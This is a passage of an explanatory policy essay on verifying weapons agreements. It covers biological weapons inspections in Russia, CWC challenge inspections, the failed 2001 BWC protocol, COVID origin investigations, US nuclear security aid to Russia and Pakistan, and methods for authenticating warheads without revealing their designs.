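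Gorbachev had made his invitation without conditions, but Soviet officials soon demanded return visits. Kelly thought they needed these partly to win over laboratory directors at home, who were shocked to have to show their secret sites to foreigners. The return visits kept the process going, but they also let Moscow shift attention to the United States. After seeing derelict bunkers and old production equipment in Arkansas, the Soviet visitors claimed that the United States had kept a weapons capability in reserve.

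Both sides came to feel unfairly treated. It was never clear whether Britain and the United States should together accept as many visits as Russia or each accept that many. American drug companies had broken no treaty, but they had to admit inspectors so that the inspections in Russia could continue. Pfizer agreed to the visits to Vigo and Groton only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the company's trade secrets had been in little danger, and the visit to Liverpool, where government advisers helped the host, went smoothly. But Pfizer's anger alarmed the whole American drug industry.

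The military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Biopreparat was on the edge of the Soviet programme, and its civilian appearance had helped to hide the military core. Russia's promise of access did not include military sites, and Russia, the United States and Britain could not agree on terms for visiting them. They argued about what counted as a military facility and about sites they ran in other countries. In 1994 the United States and Britain gave Russia a confidential account of their own former programmes, but Russia's presentation in return fell far short of what they had expected.

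The process ended quietly after a letter from the Russian foreign minister to his American counterpart in April 1996 went unanswered. By then the United States and Britain had other business with Russia that they thought more likely to succeed. The visits had confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, but they could not establish whether Russia had stopped its offensive programme. The United States still accuses Russia of having one, and Russia denies it.

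### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Trilateral visits used an early form of managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits and the host may cover or withhold what is irrelevant to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much more detailed version. It also has permanent inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

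Any member can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so one powerful state can't block it alone, as it could block an investigation in the Security Council. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

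The accusing state marks a boundary around the place it suspects. The host may propose a different boundary, but it must include the whole original area. If the inspectors and the host still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's boundary is used. In the meantime, the host must record vehicles leaving, and the inspectors may check most of them, which makes it harder to remove evidence. The host must let the team inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.

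Even then, the inspectors might not see everything. The host can remove confidential papers, switch off computers and cover secret equipment. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. A military base could therefore let inspectors test for nerve agents without revealing the composition of a new rocket fuel.

The host can also insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors may enter a limited number of buildings but choose which ones. Suppose a base has 100 buildings, five of which contain evidence of a banned programme, and the inspectors can choose 20. If they choose blindly, they have about a 68% chance of entering at least one of the five. If the host has moved all the evidence into one building, the chance falls to 20%. Good intelligence would help the inspectors choose better, but they would still have to recognise the evidence.

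A host that refuses full access, even to protect secrets, must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is keeping the treaty. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site, unless the host agrees to more, and they report on how well the host cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure.

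No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has been tested only in practice exercises. The threat of one may have discouraged some cheating, but accusers have reasons to hesitate. They may have to reveal what their spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty host can claim to be innocent. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, but it asked the OPCW to identify the chemical and did not request an inspection of Russian sites.

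Kelly concluded from the Trilateral visits that managed access needs a high level of cooperation. A covered machine looks harmless to inspectors if the host explains it believably, but the cover makes them more suspicious if the host has already lied about the room next door.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent most of the 1990s trying to add similar checks. An expert group known as VEREX met from 1992 to examine which measures were scientifically and technically possible, and formal negotiations began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text. Under it, members would declare certain laboratories and factories and accept occasional visits, and a new organisation could investigate suspicious sites and outbreaks.

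The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that other governments knew Washington had doubts, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well as the draft.

One American objection was that visits would expose trade secrets. A drug company may spend years improving a microbe or a production method, and a visitor might learn something useful even from the layout of a plant, so the industry's fear was understandable. Kelly believed that the reaction to the Pfizer visits contributed to this decision. But he also thought those visits, the industry's best-known example, had done little commercial harm. The draft protocol also left the host considerable control over routine visits.

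American officials also worried about biodefence, the research that protects soldiers and civilians against biological attack. An inspector might learn which diseases a country could not treat, which would help an enemy. But secret defensive work can look like weapons work. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its yearly declarations. American officials would probably have been suspicious if another country had done the same.

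Their most serious objection was that the protocol would not catch cheats. A government could do banned work in a small undeclared laboratory, or clean up before inspectors arrived, and a visit that found nothing might then create false confidence. The Soviet Union had hidden banned work in similar ways for years. Supporters replied that inspections could make cheating riskier and more expensive even if they did not detect every case. The Trilateral visits had found traces of past weapons work even after the hosts had time to prepare. Supporters also pointed out that some of the draft's weaknesses came from American demands, many of which Tóth had accepted in the hope of winning Washington's support.

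The United States was right that the protocol could not have proved that a country had no biological weapons, but its alternatives were less convincing. It proposed that states clear up suspicions by mutual consent, and that investigators be allowed to visit the site of a suspicious outbreak while the host kept control of the area. The European Union wanted investigations to include suspicious facilities too. Rissanen argued that American accusations against other members were a reason to have inspectors, who could test such claims.

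The dispute reached a crisis in December 2001, at the conference held about every five years to review the treaty. Less than two hours before the end, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate in return for annual meetings. The other delegations were dismayed, and the conference adjourned for a year. Members eventually agreed to annual meetings where they could discuss the Convention but not negotiate new obligations.

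### What outsiders could learn in Wuhan

The search for the origin of COVID-19 met some of the same obstacles, although it concerned an outbreak and not a suspected weapon. In early 2021 an international team organised by the WHO visited Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases. Its members worked mostly from analyses by Chinese scientists and did not receive all the raw data they wanted on early patients. In a joint report, they and the Chinese team called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the head of the WHO said it was too early to rule one out. That July the WHO proposed audits of laboratories in the area, and China rejected the plan.

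The WHO then appointed a separate expert group, which reported in June 2025. It found that most of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. But it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. One member of the group resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked for their names to be removed.

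Outsiders did obtain some evidence in early 2023, when Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic data from swabs taken at a Wuhan market and foreign researchers downloaded it. Some swabs that had tested positive for the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This showed that raccoon dogs had been in the same parts of the market as the virus, but not that they were infected or had infected anyone.

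For Sverdlovsk, wind readings were held abroad, and the victims' families could talk to foreigners once the regime had fallen. The Chinese government still controls the evidence that might settle the question in Wuhan, such as laboratory notebooks and staff medical records. Its refusal to share this evidence does not prove that a laboratory was to blame, because governments also hide things out of habit or embarrassment, and the sale of wild animals in a crowded market would embarrass it too.

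This is a problem for plans to deter attacks by identifying the culprit. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on attribution as a form of deterrence. The threat of being identified would be weaker against a government that expected to keep investigators away from the evidence.

### An AI proposal and five days of talks

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump mentioned the pandemic and reckless laboratory experiments, then announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by developing an AI-based verification system. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a political opening in the speech. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, also welcomed it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) was more sceptical, but noted that Washington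 seemed to be reconsidering more than two decades of opposition to verification.

Trump did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and pick out sites that did not fit. But because illegal programmes are rare, its warnings would be hard to use. If five of 10,000 laboratories were making weapons, a system that flagged 90% of those five and only 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms and four or five correct ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. Somebody would still have to visit the sites or persuade the host countries to explain them.

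The United States does not appear to have published a design since the speech. In August 2026 UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House had cut its biosecurity staff from about 30 under President Biden to a handful, and that at times nobody had worked on the subject full-time. Other parts of the government may be working on the proposal, but the cuts do not suggest it is a high priority.

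Russia now presents itself as a leading advocate of inspections. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*. He also accused unnamed states of suspicious biological activity abroad. His proposal would be more credible if Russia admitted foreigners to the military sites it closed to them in the 1990s.

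The last review conference, in 2022, set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. Members have been discussing verification again there, as compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. The chairman proposed a text in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that delegates could not agree on a final report that December. Guthrie (2026) reports that they provisionally agreed on more of the text when they met again in February 2026.

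The Convention's small support unit calculated that states had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text by the end of another session in August (CBW Events, 2026). The figure is a poor measure of how close they are to a deal, because the remaining sentences may be the ones that matter most. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described progress in August on a body to review new science and a continuing dispute about trade. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons.

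The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group can only make recommendations to the next review conference. That conference is due in 2027, but no dates had been set when CBW Events (2026) reported on the August talks. The Convention's members take such decisions by consensus, so a single government could block even a modest plan for inspections.

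## Helping a rival guard its nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons when it collapsed in 1991. It had guarded them largely by keeping staff under heavy surveillance, many of them in closed cities, with severe penalties for breaking the rules. This system weakened along with the state. Members of the US Congress worried that somebody might lose, steal or sell a weapon or the material for one, and that unpaid scientists might sell what they knew.

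Congress responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It paid to dismantle and guard weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Unlike the WHO's smallpox inspectors, who can only recommend improvements, American officials could offer to pay for them, but they then had to show Congress what the money had bought.

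Russia's highly enriched uranium and plutonium, about 600 tonnes in all, were as much of a worry as its warheads. Somebody could build a bomb from as little as 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium. Neither is very radioactive, so one or two people could carry enough for a bomb in portable containers.

### What the money bought

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the aid closely. According to its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), Congress authorised $6.4 billion for threat reduction from 1992 to 2003. By September 2002 the Defense and Energy Departments had committed $1.8 billion of this to security in Russia, nearly all of it for nuclear sites. Much of the rest paid for destroying weapons or finding civilian work for weapons scientists.

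The Energy Department upgraded buildings that held nuclear material in two stages. In the first, workers bricked up windows, fitted stronger doors and put seals on containers, and a new rule barred anyone from handling the material alone. The second stage added motion detectors, cameras, alarm stations and computerised records of how much material each building held. Without good records, managers might never notice an employee stealing small amounts of material over time.

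To help secure warheads, the Defense Department repaired railcars and supplied fencing, a computerised inventory system and equipment to test guards for drugs and alcohol. A small part of the money went to biological sites, where it paid for work such as a triple fence around the buildings at VECTOR that held smallpox.

The equipment helped only if people used it properly. A February 2001 GAO report included a photograph of a gate left open and unattended at a Russian nuclear facility.

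The table shows how far the work had got by January 2003, except that the figure for fencing dates from spring 2002.

| Sites in Russia | American access | Work done |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval fuel sites | Generally good | Finished at 85 of 110 buildings |
| Nuclear weapons complex | None at 98 of 133 buildings | Finished at 14 of 133 buildings |
| Navy warhead sites | Visits to most sites | At least a first round of upgrades at 33 of 36 sites |
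| Defence Ministry warhead stores | Two demonstration sites | 42 of 123 kilometres of fencing installed |

Altogether the Energy Department had helped protect 38% of Russia's weapons-usable material. Most of the rest was in the weapons complex, where Americans had the least access. The work on warheads sped up later. According to GAO, the two departments reported that by February 2007 they had helped improve security at 62 warhead sites, and they planned to help 35 more by the end of 2008. These figures measure installed equipment, which is easier to count than prevented thefts.

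### Paying for fences that nobody could inspect

American officials wanted to visit the buildings to confirm what was inside, design a suitable system, and check that workers had installed it and staff were using it. The Energy Department once spent about $1 million on a building in the closed city of Snezhinsk that its staff had never been allowed to enter. It later adopted a stricter policy and would not normally pay for upgrades without access.

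Russia had good reasons to refuse. An adversary could use a list of warhead storage sites to choose targets, and Russian law classified much of this information as state secrets. Officials in the weapons complex told GAO they were very unlikely ever to let Americans into the most sensitive areas.

The dispute over fencing shows what could happen when neither side gave way. The Russian military said it needed 123 kilometres of new fence for 52 locations but would not name them. The Defense Department bought the fence and began delivering it in late 1997, but refused to pay for installation, at about $1 million a kilometre, unless its staff could see the sites. The Russian military agreed to install the fence itself, ran short of money, and reported in 2002 that about a third was up. It did not say where, so the Americans could not check the report.

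Officials tried several compromises. At Snezhinsk, Americans used photographs and video to assess the weaknesses of one part of a building they could not enter, though pictures can mislead if the host decides what to film. The Defense Department also spent $35 million on testing equipment at a centre near Moscow, where both sides could see that the alarms worked without going near a warhead. This could not show that anyone had installed them elsewhere.

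Limited visits worked better. American officials did not need to enter the bunkers, because most of the new equipment was at the perimeter, the gates and the guard buildings. The Russian Navy accepted visits on these terms. Energy Department teams went to some of its sites as many as four times, but by 2003 they had not visited nine of the 33 naval sites they had helped improve.

The Russian Navy had asked for American help with its warheads in 1998, which probably made it more willing to let Americans into its sites. Officials also suggested that it was easier to admit the Energy Department's civilian experts than the Defense Department's military staff. Access was also good at Russia's chemical weapons stores, where Russia had less left to hide because it had already declared them and admitted international inspectors.

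Formal agreements sometimes made access worse. In September 2001 the Energy Department and Russia's atomic energy ministry agreed on who could visit, how often and for how long. The ministry then used the agreement to turn GAO auditors away from two sites because their names were not on the list. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, also reported that both U.S. departments had trouble getting into warhead sites even after completing upgrades there.

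### The dispute over the Mayak store

After the Soviet collapse, Russian officials said that a shortage of secure storage might slow the dismantling of warheads. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but in 1992 the Defense Department agreed to help design a storage facility for material from the warheads. The site was Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals.

The United States meant to pay half the cost of the store, or about $275 million. In April 1998 Russia said it could not contribute significant funds in future. By early 1999 the United States planned to spend up to $413 million on a store half the size, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999). Russian officials also asked for extras including a garage, a car wash and a bus station. The Defense Department rejected almost all of these but agreed to pay for a fire station.

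The harder argument was about where the plutonium came from. The United States wanted evidence that it came from dismantled warheads, because otherwise Russia could fill the store with plutonium that had never been in a weapon and keep its warheads intact. Congress blocked some of the funding until the two governments reached an agreement on openness about the store's use.

Russia was willing to let Americans confirm that the plutonium was weapons grade, meaning isotopically pure enough for a warhead. It also offered written pledges that the material came from weapons. But it would not let the Americans measure the shape of the pieces, and it planned to reshape every piece before sending it to Mayak. Russian negotiators said this was to keep sensitive information from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include many countries without nuclear weapons.

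The Americans asked to take their measurements before the plutonium was reshaped. Russia refused, partly because of what the measurements might reveal and partly because the United States was not paying for anything at the plant that did the work. Defense Department officials then planned to make the measurements a condition of any aid for preparing and transporting the plutonium, which could have cost about $650 million.

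A measurement showing that the plutonium was weapons-grade would have ruled out ordinary plutonium from power stations. It could not have shown whether the metal came from a warhead or had always been in storage, and the pledges rested only on Russia's word. The metal's shape was better evidence because it was closer to the weapon's design, but Russia wanted to hide it for the same reason. In 1999 the negotiators had not agreed on a way to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Scientists have since worked on such methods.

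They had made more progress on what would happen once the plutonium was inside. Under a draft agreement, Russia would promise that, except in an emergency, it would not remove the plutonium before agreeing on assurances that it would not go back into weapons. American monitors could inspect the store six times a year and download data from the sensors that tracked each container. They could also choose up to 120 storage shafts a year at random, check the containers' tags and scan one container from each shaft.

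Those 120 shafts were about 4% of the roughly 3,000 in total. If containers had vanished from 30 shafts, a year's sample would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one of them. If they had vanished from one shaft, the chance would have been only 4%, although an average shaft would have held about 16 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two bombs. Random checks could therefore expose a large diversion by the Russian government, but stopping a small theft would depend mostly on the sensors and Russia's own guards.

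In January 2003 the United States still planned to spend $385 million on the smaller store, according to GAO. A strong building would make the plutonium harder to steal wherever it had come from. But Washington also wanted the store to show that Russia was giving up weapons, and for that purpose the plutonium's origin mattered.

### Buying the uranium

The United States had an easier time when it bought Russian material. In February 1993 it agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons over 20 years. That was enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was unusable in weapons, then shipped it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, according to GAO.

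American monitors gained access to four plants in closed Russian cities, and the United States kept a permanent monitoring office in Russia. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper on that office, explains that the agreement was meant to avoid the rigid procedures of earlier arms control treaties. Russia also had the right to check that Americans used the fuel only for peaceful purposes. Because each side inspected the other, the arrangement was less humiliating for Russia than accepting aid.

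The sale gave Russia a steady reason to cooperate, since it was paid for what it delivered. It also simplified some of the checking, because diluted uranium contains no trace of a warhead's shape and the buyer could measure it freely on arrival. Monitors still had to visit the Russian plants for evidence that the uranium had come from weapons. But once the fuel was in America, Russia could not secretly put it back into a warhead, as it could with the plutonium at Mayak.

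Money could both sustain and interrupt the arrangement. By the end of 1999, deliveries were about 19 tonnes behind schedule, partly because Russia was unhappy with its revenue, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Deliveries continued, though, and Russia completed the 500 tonnes in 2013. At one time the fuel generated nearly a tenth of America's electricity.

The method is hard to copy because it only works for dangerous materials that have a valuable peaceful use. Power companies wanted the uranium, but there was little demand for plutonium from warheads, and there is no legal market for smallpox.

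### How the cooperation ended

The legal agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme in Russia expired in June 2013, after Russia said it would not renew it on the old terms. Joint work with the Russian Defence Ministry ended, according to *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. The US Energy Department's work at civilian sites and in the weapons complex continued under another agreement.

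After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions and suspended most peaceful nuclear cooperation with Russia, but tried to keep the security work going. That December in Moscow, Russian officials told the Americans that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would no longer accept help with security, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer let their country appear weak and in need of American help.

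The halt left upgrades unfinished at eight Rosatom sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). At one site, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of modern fencing, guard towers and sensors. The managers planned to complete the job, but the Americans could not go back to check. At another site, Russia never signed a $1 million contract to move the guards' building closer to what they were protecting.

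Starting with the 2015 budget, Congress largely barred the Energy Department from paying for new nuclear security work in Russia. The energy secretary could waive the ban, but none had done so by the time GAO published *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020). Russia would discuss security only if the United States also discussed nuclear energy and science, a condition American officials had refused.

GAO found that by 2020 outsiders knew little about security at individual Russian sites. Russia had improved its regulations, but the people GAO interviewed mostly did not know whether sites followed them. The American teams' observations dated mainly from 2014 or earlier, so by 2026 they were about twelve years old. Some of the cameras and monitors supplied in the early years were out of date when the work stopped.

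Outside experts told GAO in 2020 that theft by employees was the greatest threat to Russia's nuclear material. They thought the sites were probably still protected against outsiders but gave too little attention to their own staff. One expert said the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which might reduce the danger for a time, but feared that managers would rely on guards and neglect record-keeping. GAO consulted only six outside experts, and Russia refused its request to interview officials.

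### Pakistan and the coded locks

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might get hold of one. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million over six years on a secret programme to help Pakistan protect its arsenal (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, 2007).

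Pakistan accepted the aid but would not reveal where its warheads were or exactly how it had used the equipment, according to *Holes Emerge in Secret US Shield of Pakistan Nukes* (Quinn, 2007), a summary of the report. One American official said, "You are never sure what you really accomplished." Pakistan's Foreign Office called the story distorted and said its limits on such cooperation had always been clear (*N-weapons security report distorted*, Dawn, 2007).

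Pakistan had more to fear from openness than Russia did. Its arsenal was much smaller, at an estimated 110 to 130 warheads in 2016, so each disclosed location would expose a larger share of it. The United States also had secret plans to secure the weapons if they seemed likely to fall into the wrong hands, and American officials worried that they did not know every weapon's location, according to AFP's *US has secret plans to safeguard Pakistan's nukes* (2007). Knowing the locations would help Americans seize the warheads as well as protect them.

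The two countries' mistrust also affected a discussion about permissive action links, coded locks designed to block a step needed to arm a nuclear weapon until somebody enters the correct code. Senior commanders can keep the code from the troops who hold the weapon, so that neither a thief nor a disobedient officer can simply set it off. A thief with enough time and skill might still take the weapon apart for its uranium or plutonium, so the weapon still needs guards.

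The Bush administration considered sharing this lock technology with Pakistan but decided that legal restrictions prevented it, according to the New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). The United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive matters of nuclear security but had refused to share the locks with China. The Columbia Journalism Review noted a conflicting MSNBC report that Americans had helped Pakistan with such locks.

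The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not one of the five. Fitting a lock to a bomb might require Americans to work with the weapon's design, even though the lock would not make the bomb more powerful. George Bunn, a lawyer who had helped to negotiate the treaty, thought it unclear whether such help would be legal.

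Pakistanis objected too, because they suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. A buyer can test whether a lock opens with the right code and stays shut with a wrong one, but it is much harder to prove that no other signal or code will affect it, especially if the supplier keeps the design secret.

Americans could avoid this by explaining the general principles and leaving Pakistani engineers to build the lock. Pakistan would not have to trust an American component, and the United States would reveal less about its own weapons. But American officials would have no direct way to know whether the lock worked or whether Pakistan had fitted it to every warhead.

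Locks could also give thieves more chances to steal a weapon, because commanders who trust the locks may feel safe keeping weapons assembled and spreading them among more bases. Whether sharing the technology makes theft less likely therefore depends partly on how the weapons were stored before.

### Whether the help rewards carelessness

An American taxpayer might reasonably object to paying to guard weapons that could be aimed at the United States, since Russia can spend the money it saves on missiles. Mayak gives this objection some support, because Russia stopped paying its share and the United States took on about 90% of the construction cost.

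Russia received the fencing free and still failed to find the money to install most of it, which suggests that American aid was not freeing up Russian money for missiles. Without the aid, Russia would most likely have had worse fences, and its missiles might have received no more money than before. The United States was also paying for its own protection, because a thief could take a stolen warhead anywhere.

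American officials tried to limit the military benefit to Russia. Guidelines issued in January 2003 allowed aid for warhead stores and rail transfer points but stopped most aid to operational sites, such as piers where submarines carried nuclear weapons. The Energy Department had already installed a first round of upgrades at 24 such naval sites and had to cancel further work at many of them. The restrictions reduced the risk of strengthening Russia's forces, but a warhead stolen from a pier could do as much damage as one stolen from a store.

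The aid might also lead governments to expect money if they neglect security. The best way to address this is to help a country that cannot afford good security, but require it to take over the costs as it recovers. The Energy Department was trying to do this, and had planned to support Russian sites until January 2018 while they took on more of the work.

The programme regularly rated 25 sites on whether they could maintain their own security, considering training, repairs, budgets and other factors. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last round of assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ones fell by about half. Many sites still had low scores when Russia ended the programme three years early. Some people GAO interviewed in 2020 believed that Russia was now paying enough for security, but others doubted it. A few feared that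 in a recession, site managers would cut security first because it earned them no money.

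## Checking a warhead without learning its design

American officials could help Russia guard its warheads without examining one. An agreement to dismantle warheads would require some examination, because each side would want evidence that the objects the other took apart were real warheads. An inspector who opened a warhead's container would see the design. Radiation passes through the container's wall, so an inspector could measure it from outside, but a thorough measurement would also reveal the design.

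Past treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. But nobody monitored the warheads taken off missiles to meet the limit, so either country could have stored them for later use (MIT News, 2016). Stored warheads are little use in a surprise attack, the danger that most worried the negotiators, but someone could still steal them. New START has now expired with nothing to replace it (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

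### The Black Sea experiment

On 5 July 1989 a group of American physicists took a radiation detector aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launch tubes. The Soviet government had arranged the visit with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Cochran, who led the American team, wrote that the US government had opposed the experiment. Before then, neither superpower had knowingly let outsiders bring such a precise detector close to one of its warheads.

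The detector measured gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but usually carry more energy. Uranium and plutonium each have several isotopes, versions of the element that differ slightly in mass, and each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that readings on the launch tube showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. The researchers thought their equipment could probably have identified both from four metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Soviet Navy also detected the warhead, using a neutron detector on a helicopter.

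The conditions were easy because the launcher stood above the deck, unshielded. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) reports that instruments can detect ordinary unshielded warheads from tens of metres away. Shielding could hide a warhead, so a detector that finds nothing doesn't prove that a launch tube is empty. Finding plutonium doesn't prove that the tube holds a warhead either, since a plain lump of the same metal would emit gamma rays at the same energies.

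The American team said such an inspection did not reveal the warhead's design in detail. This is plausible for a few readings through a launch tube, but longer or closer measurements would reveal more. Surrounding material absorbs some gamma rays more than others, so the relative strengths of the rays that get through give clues about the layers of material. An inspector with a powerful X-ray machine could even make an image of the dense core.

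### Attributes and templates

One approach is to test for attributes, which are properties that the two sides agree any real warhead of the relevant kind should have. The inspector might test whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium weighs more than a certain amount, and whether its mixture of isotopes is typical of weapons. The inspector learns whether the object passes each test but doesn't see the measurements.

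The true mass is secret, so the agreed minimum has to be well below it. If a warhead contained 4 kilograms of plutonium and the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms, the host could put 2 kilograms in a container, in any shape, and keep the rest for another weapon. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the two sides have set the limits, the host knows exactly which tricks will work. Even the choice of attributes might reveal something secret, because the attributes have to describe real warheads.

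The other approach is to compare the object with a template, a set of measurements from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A fake would have to match the reference in everything the inspector measures, which is much harder than passing a few broad tests. The comparison can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But detailed measurements of a real warhead are highly secret, and the method fails if the reference warhead is not genuine.

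Both approaches have usually relied on an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed result. In a simple version, a detector and a computer sit inside a closed box with a green light and a red light on the outside. The computer analyses the full measurements and turns on the green light if the object passes.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a system of this kind under the Trilateral Initiative. The aim was to place the two countries' excess weapons material under IAEA monitoring. The equipment had to hide design secrets from the agency's inspectors, a concern Russia had also raised about the Mayak store.

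The three parties developed an attribute system with information barriers. It checked that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium had at least an agreed mass, and that its isotopes were within agreed limits. Mayhew and colleagues consider this the project's most notable contribution because it let inspectors confirm key facts about weapons material without access to secret data. Co-author Laura Rockwood, a lawyer, took part in the negotiations, so the report draws on first-hand experience but is not an outside assessment.

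Even if the system had worked perfectly, it could not have shown that the material came from a warhead, let alone that the container held a complete one. When the initiative ended, the parties had considered approaches only for plutonium, although many weapons also contain highly enriched uranium.

The three parties never put the system into regular use. Mayhew and colleagues blame a loss of political momentum and two unresolved questions: how inspectors could be sure that the equipment was genuine, and what would count as irreversibly removing the material from weapons use. Better equipment might have settled the first question, but it would not have restored political momentum.

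From 2007 to 2015, Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help check the dismantling of another country's warheads. The United States and Sweden joined them for a further project from 2015 to 2019, which included work on information barriers.

### The double trust problem

Both the host and the inspector have to trust an information barrier. The host worries that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter that would pass secrets to the inspector, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light for a fake warhead. Specialists call the host's checks certification and the inspector's checks authentication.

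The two sides could design the box together and agree on every part. This would prevent many tricks, but it would not show that the box used in an inspection matched the design. The box would probably stay with the host between inspections, which would give the host time to tamper with it. The host would not want the inspector to take the box home after it had measured a real warhead, because some trace of the measurements might remain inside.

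Random choice can help with both problems. Suppose the host has to supply ten identical boxes, and the inspector picks one at random to use in the test and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10% chance that she uses it and a 90% chance that she takes it apart. If the host has rigged all ten, she has nine chances to notice. The used box never has to leave the site. However, the method only works if she recognises the tampering, and a change to a computer chip may be almost invisible.

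Some specialists therefore favour simple or old processors. The 6502, a 1975 chip used in early home computers such as the Apple II, has only a few thousand transistors, while a modern processor has billions, so an expert with a microscope could realistically compare the old chip with its known design. Its makers also had no reason to expect anyone to use it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have built in a secret way to cheat. But somebody could still alter the software, the detector or the wiring around it.

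Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) say in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* that proving an electronic barrier has no hidden functions is very hard and may never be done satisfactorily. They were promoting an alternative, but the Trilateral Initiative's trouble with authentication lends their claim some support. A safer method would never record the secret information.

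### A proof that reveals nothing else

Cryptographers had already developed a similar method for mathematical statements, called a zero-knowledge proof, and later used it to check computing. It convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a large random number and puts that many marbles in each bucket.

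Bob looks inside nine of the pairs and finds that the buckets in each pair match, which makes him fairly confident about the tenth. Alice then pours one bag into each of the last two buckets without letting him look inside first. Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals are equal, the bags probably held the same number, but he can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

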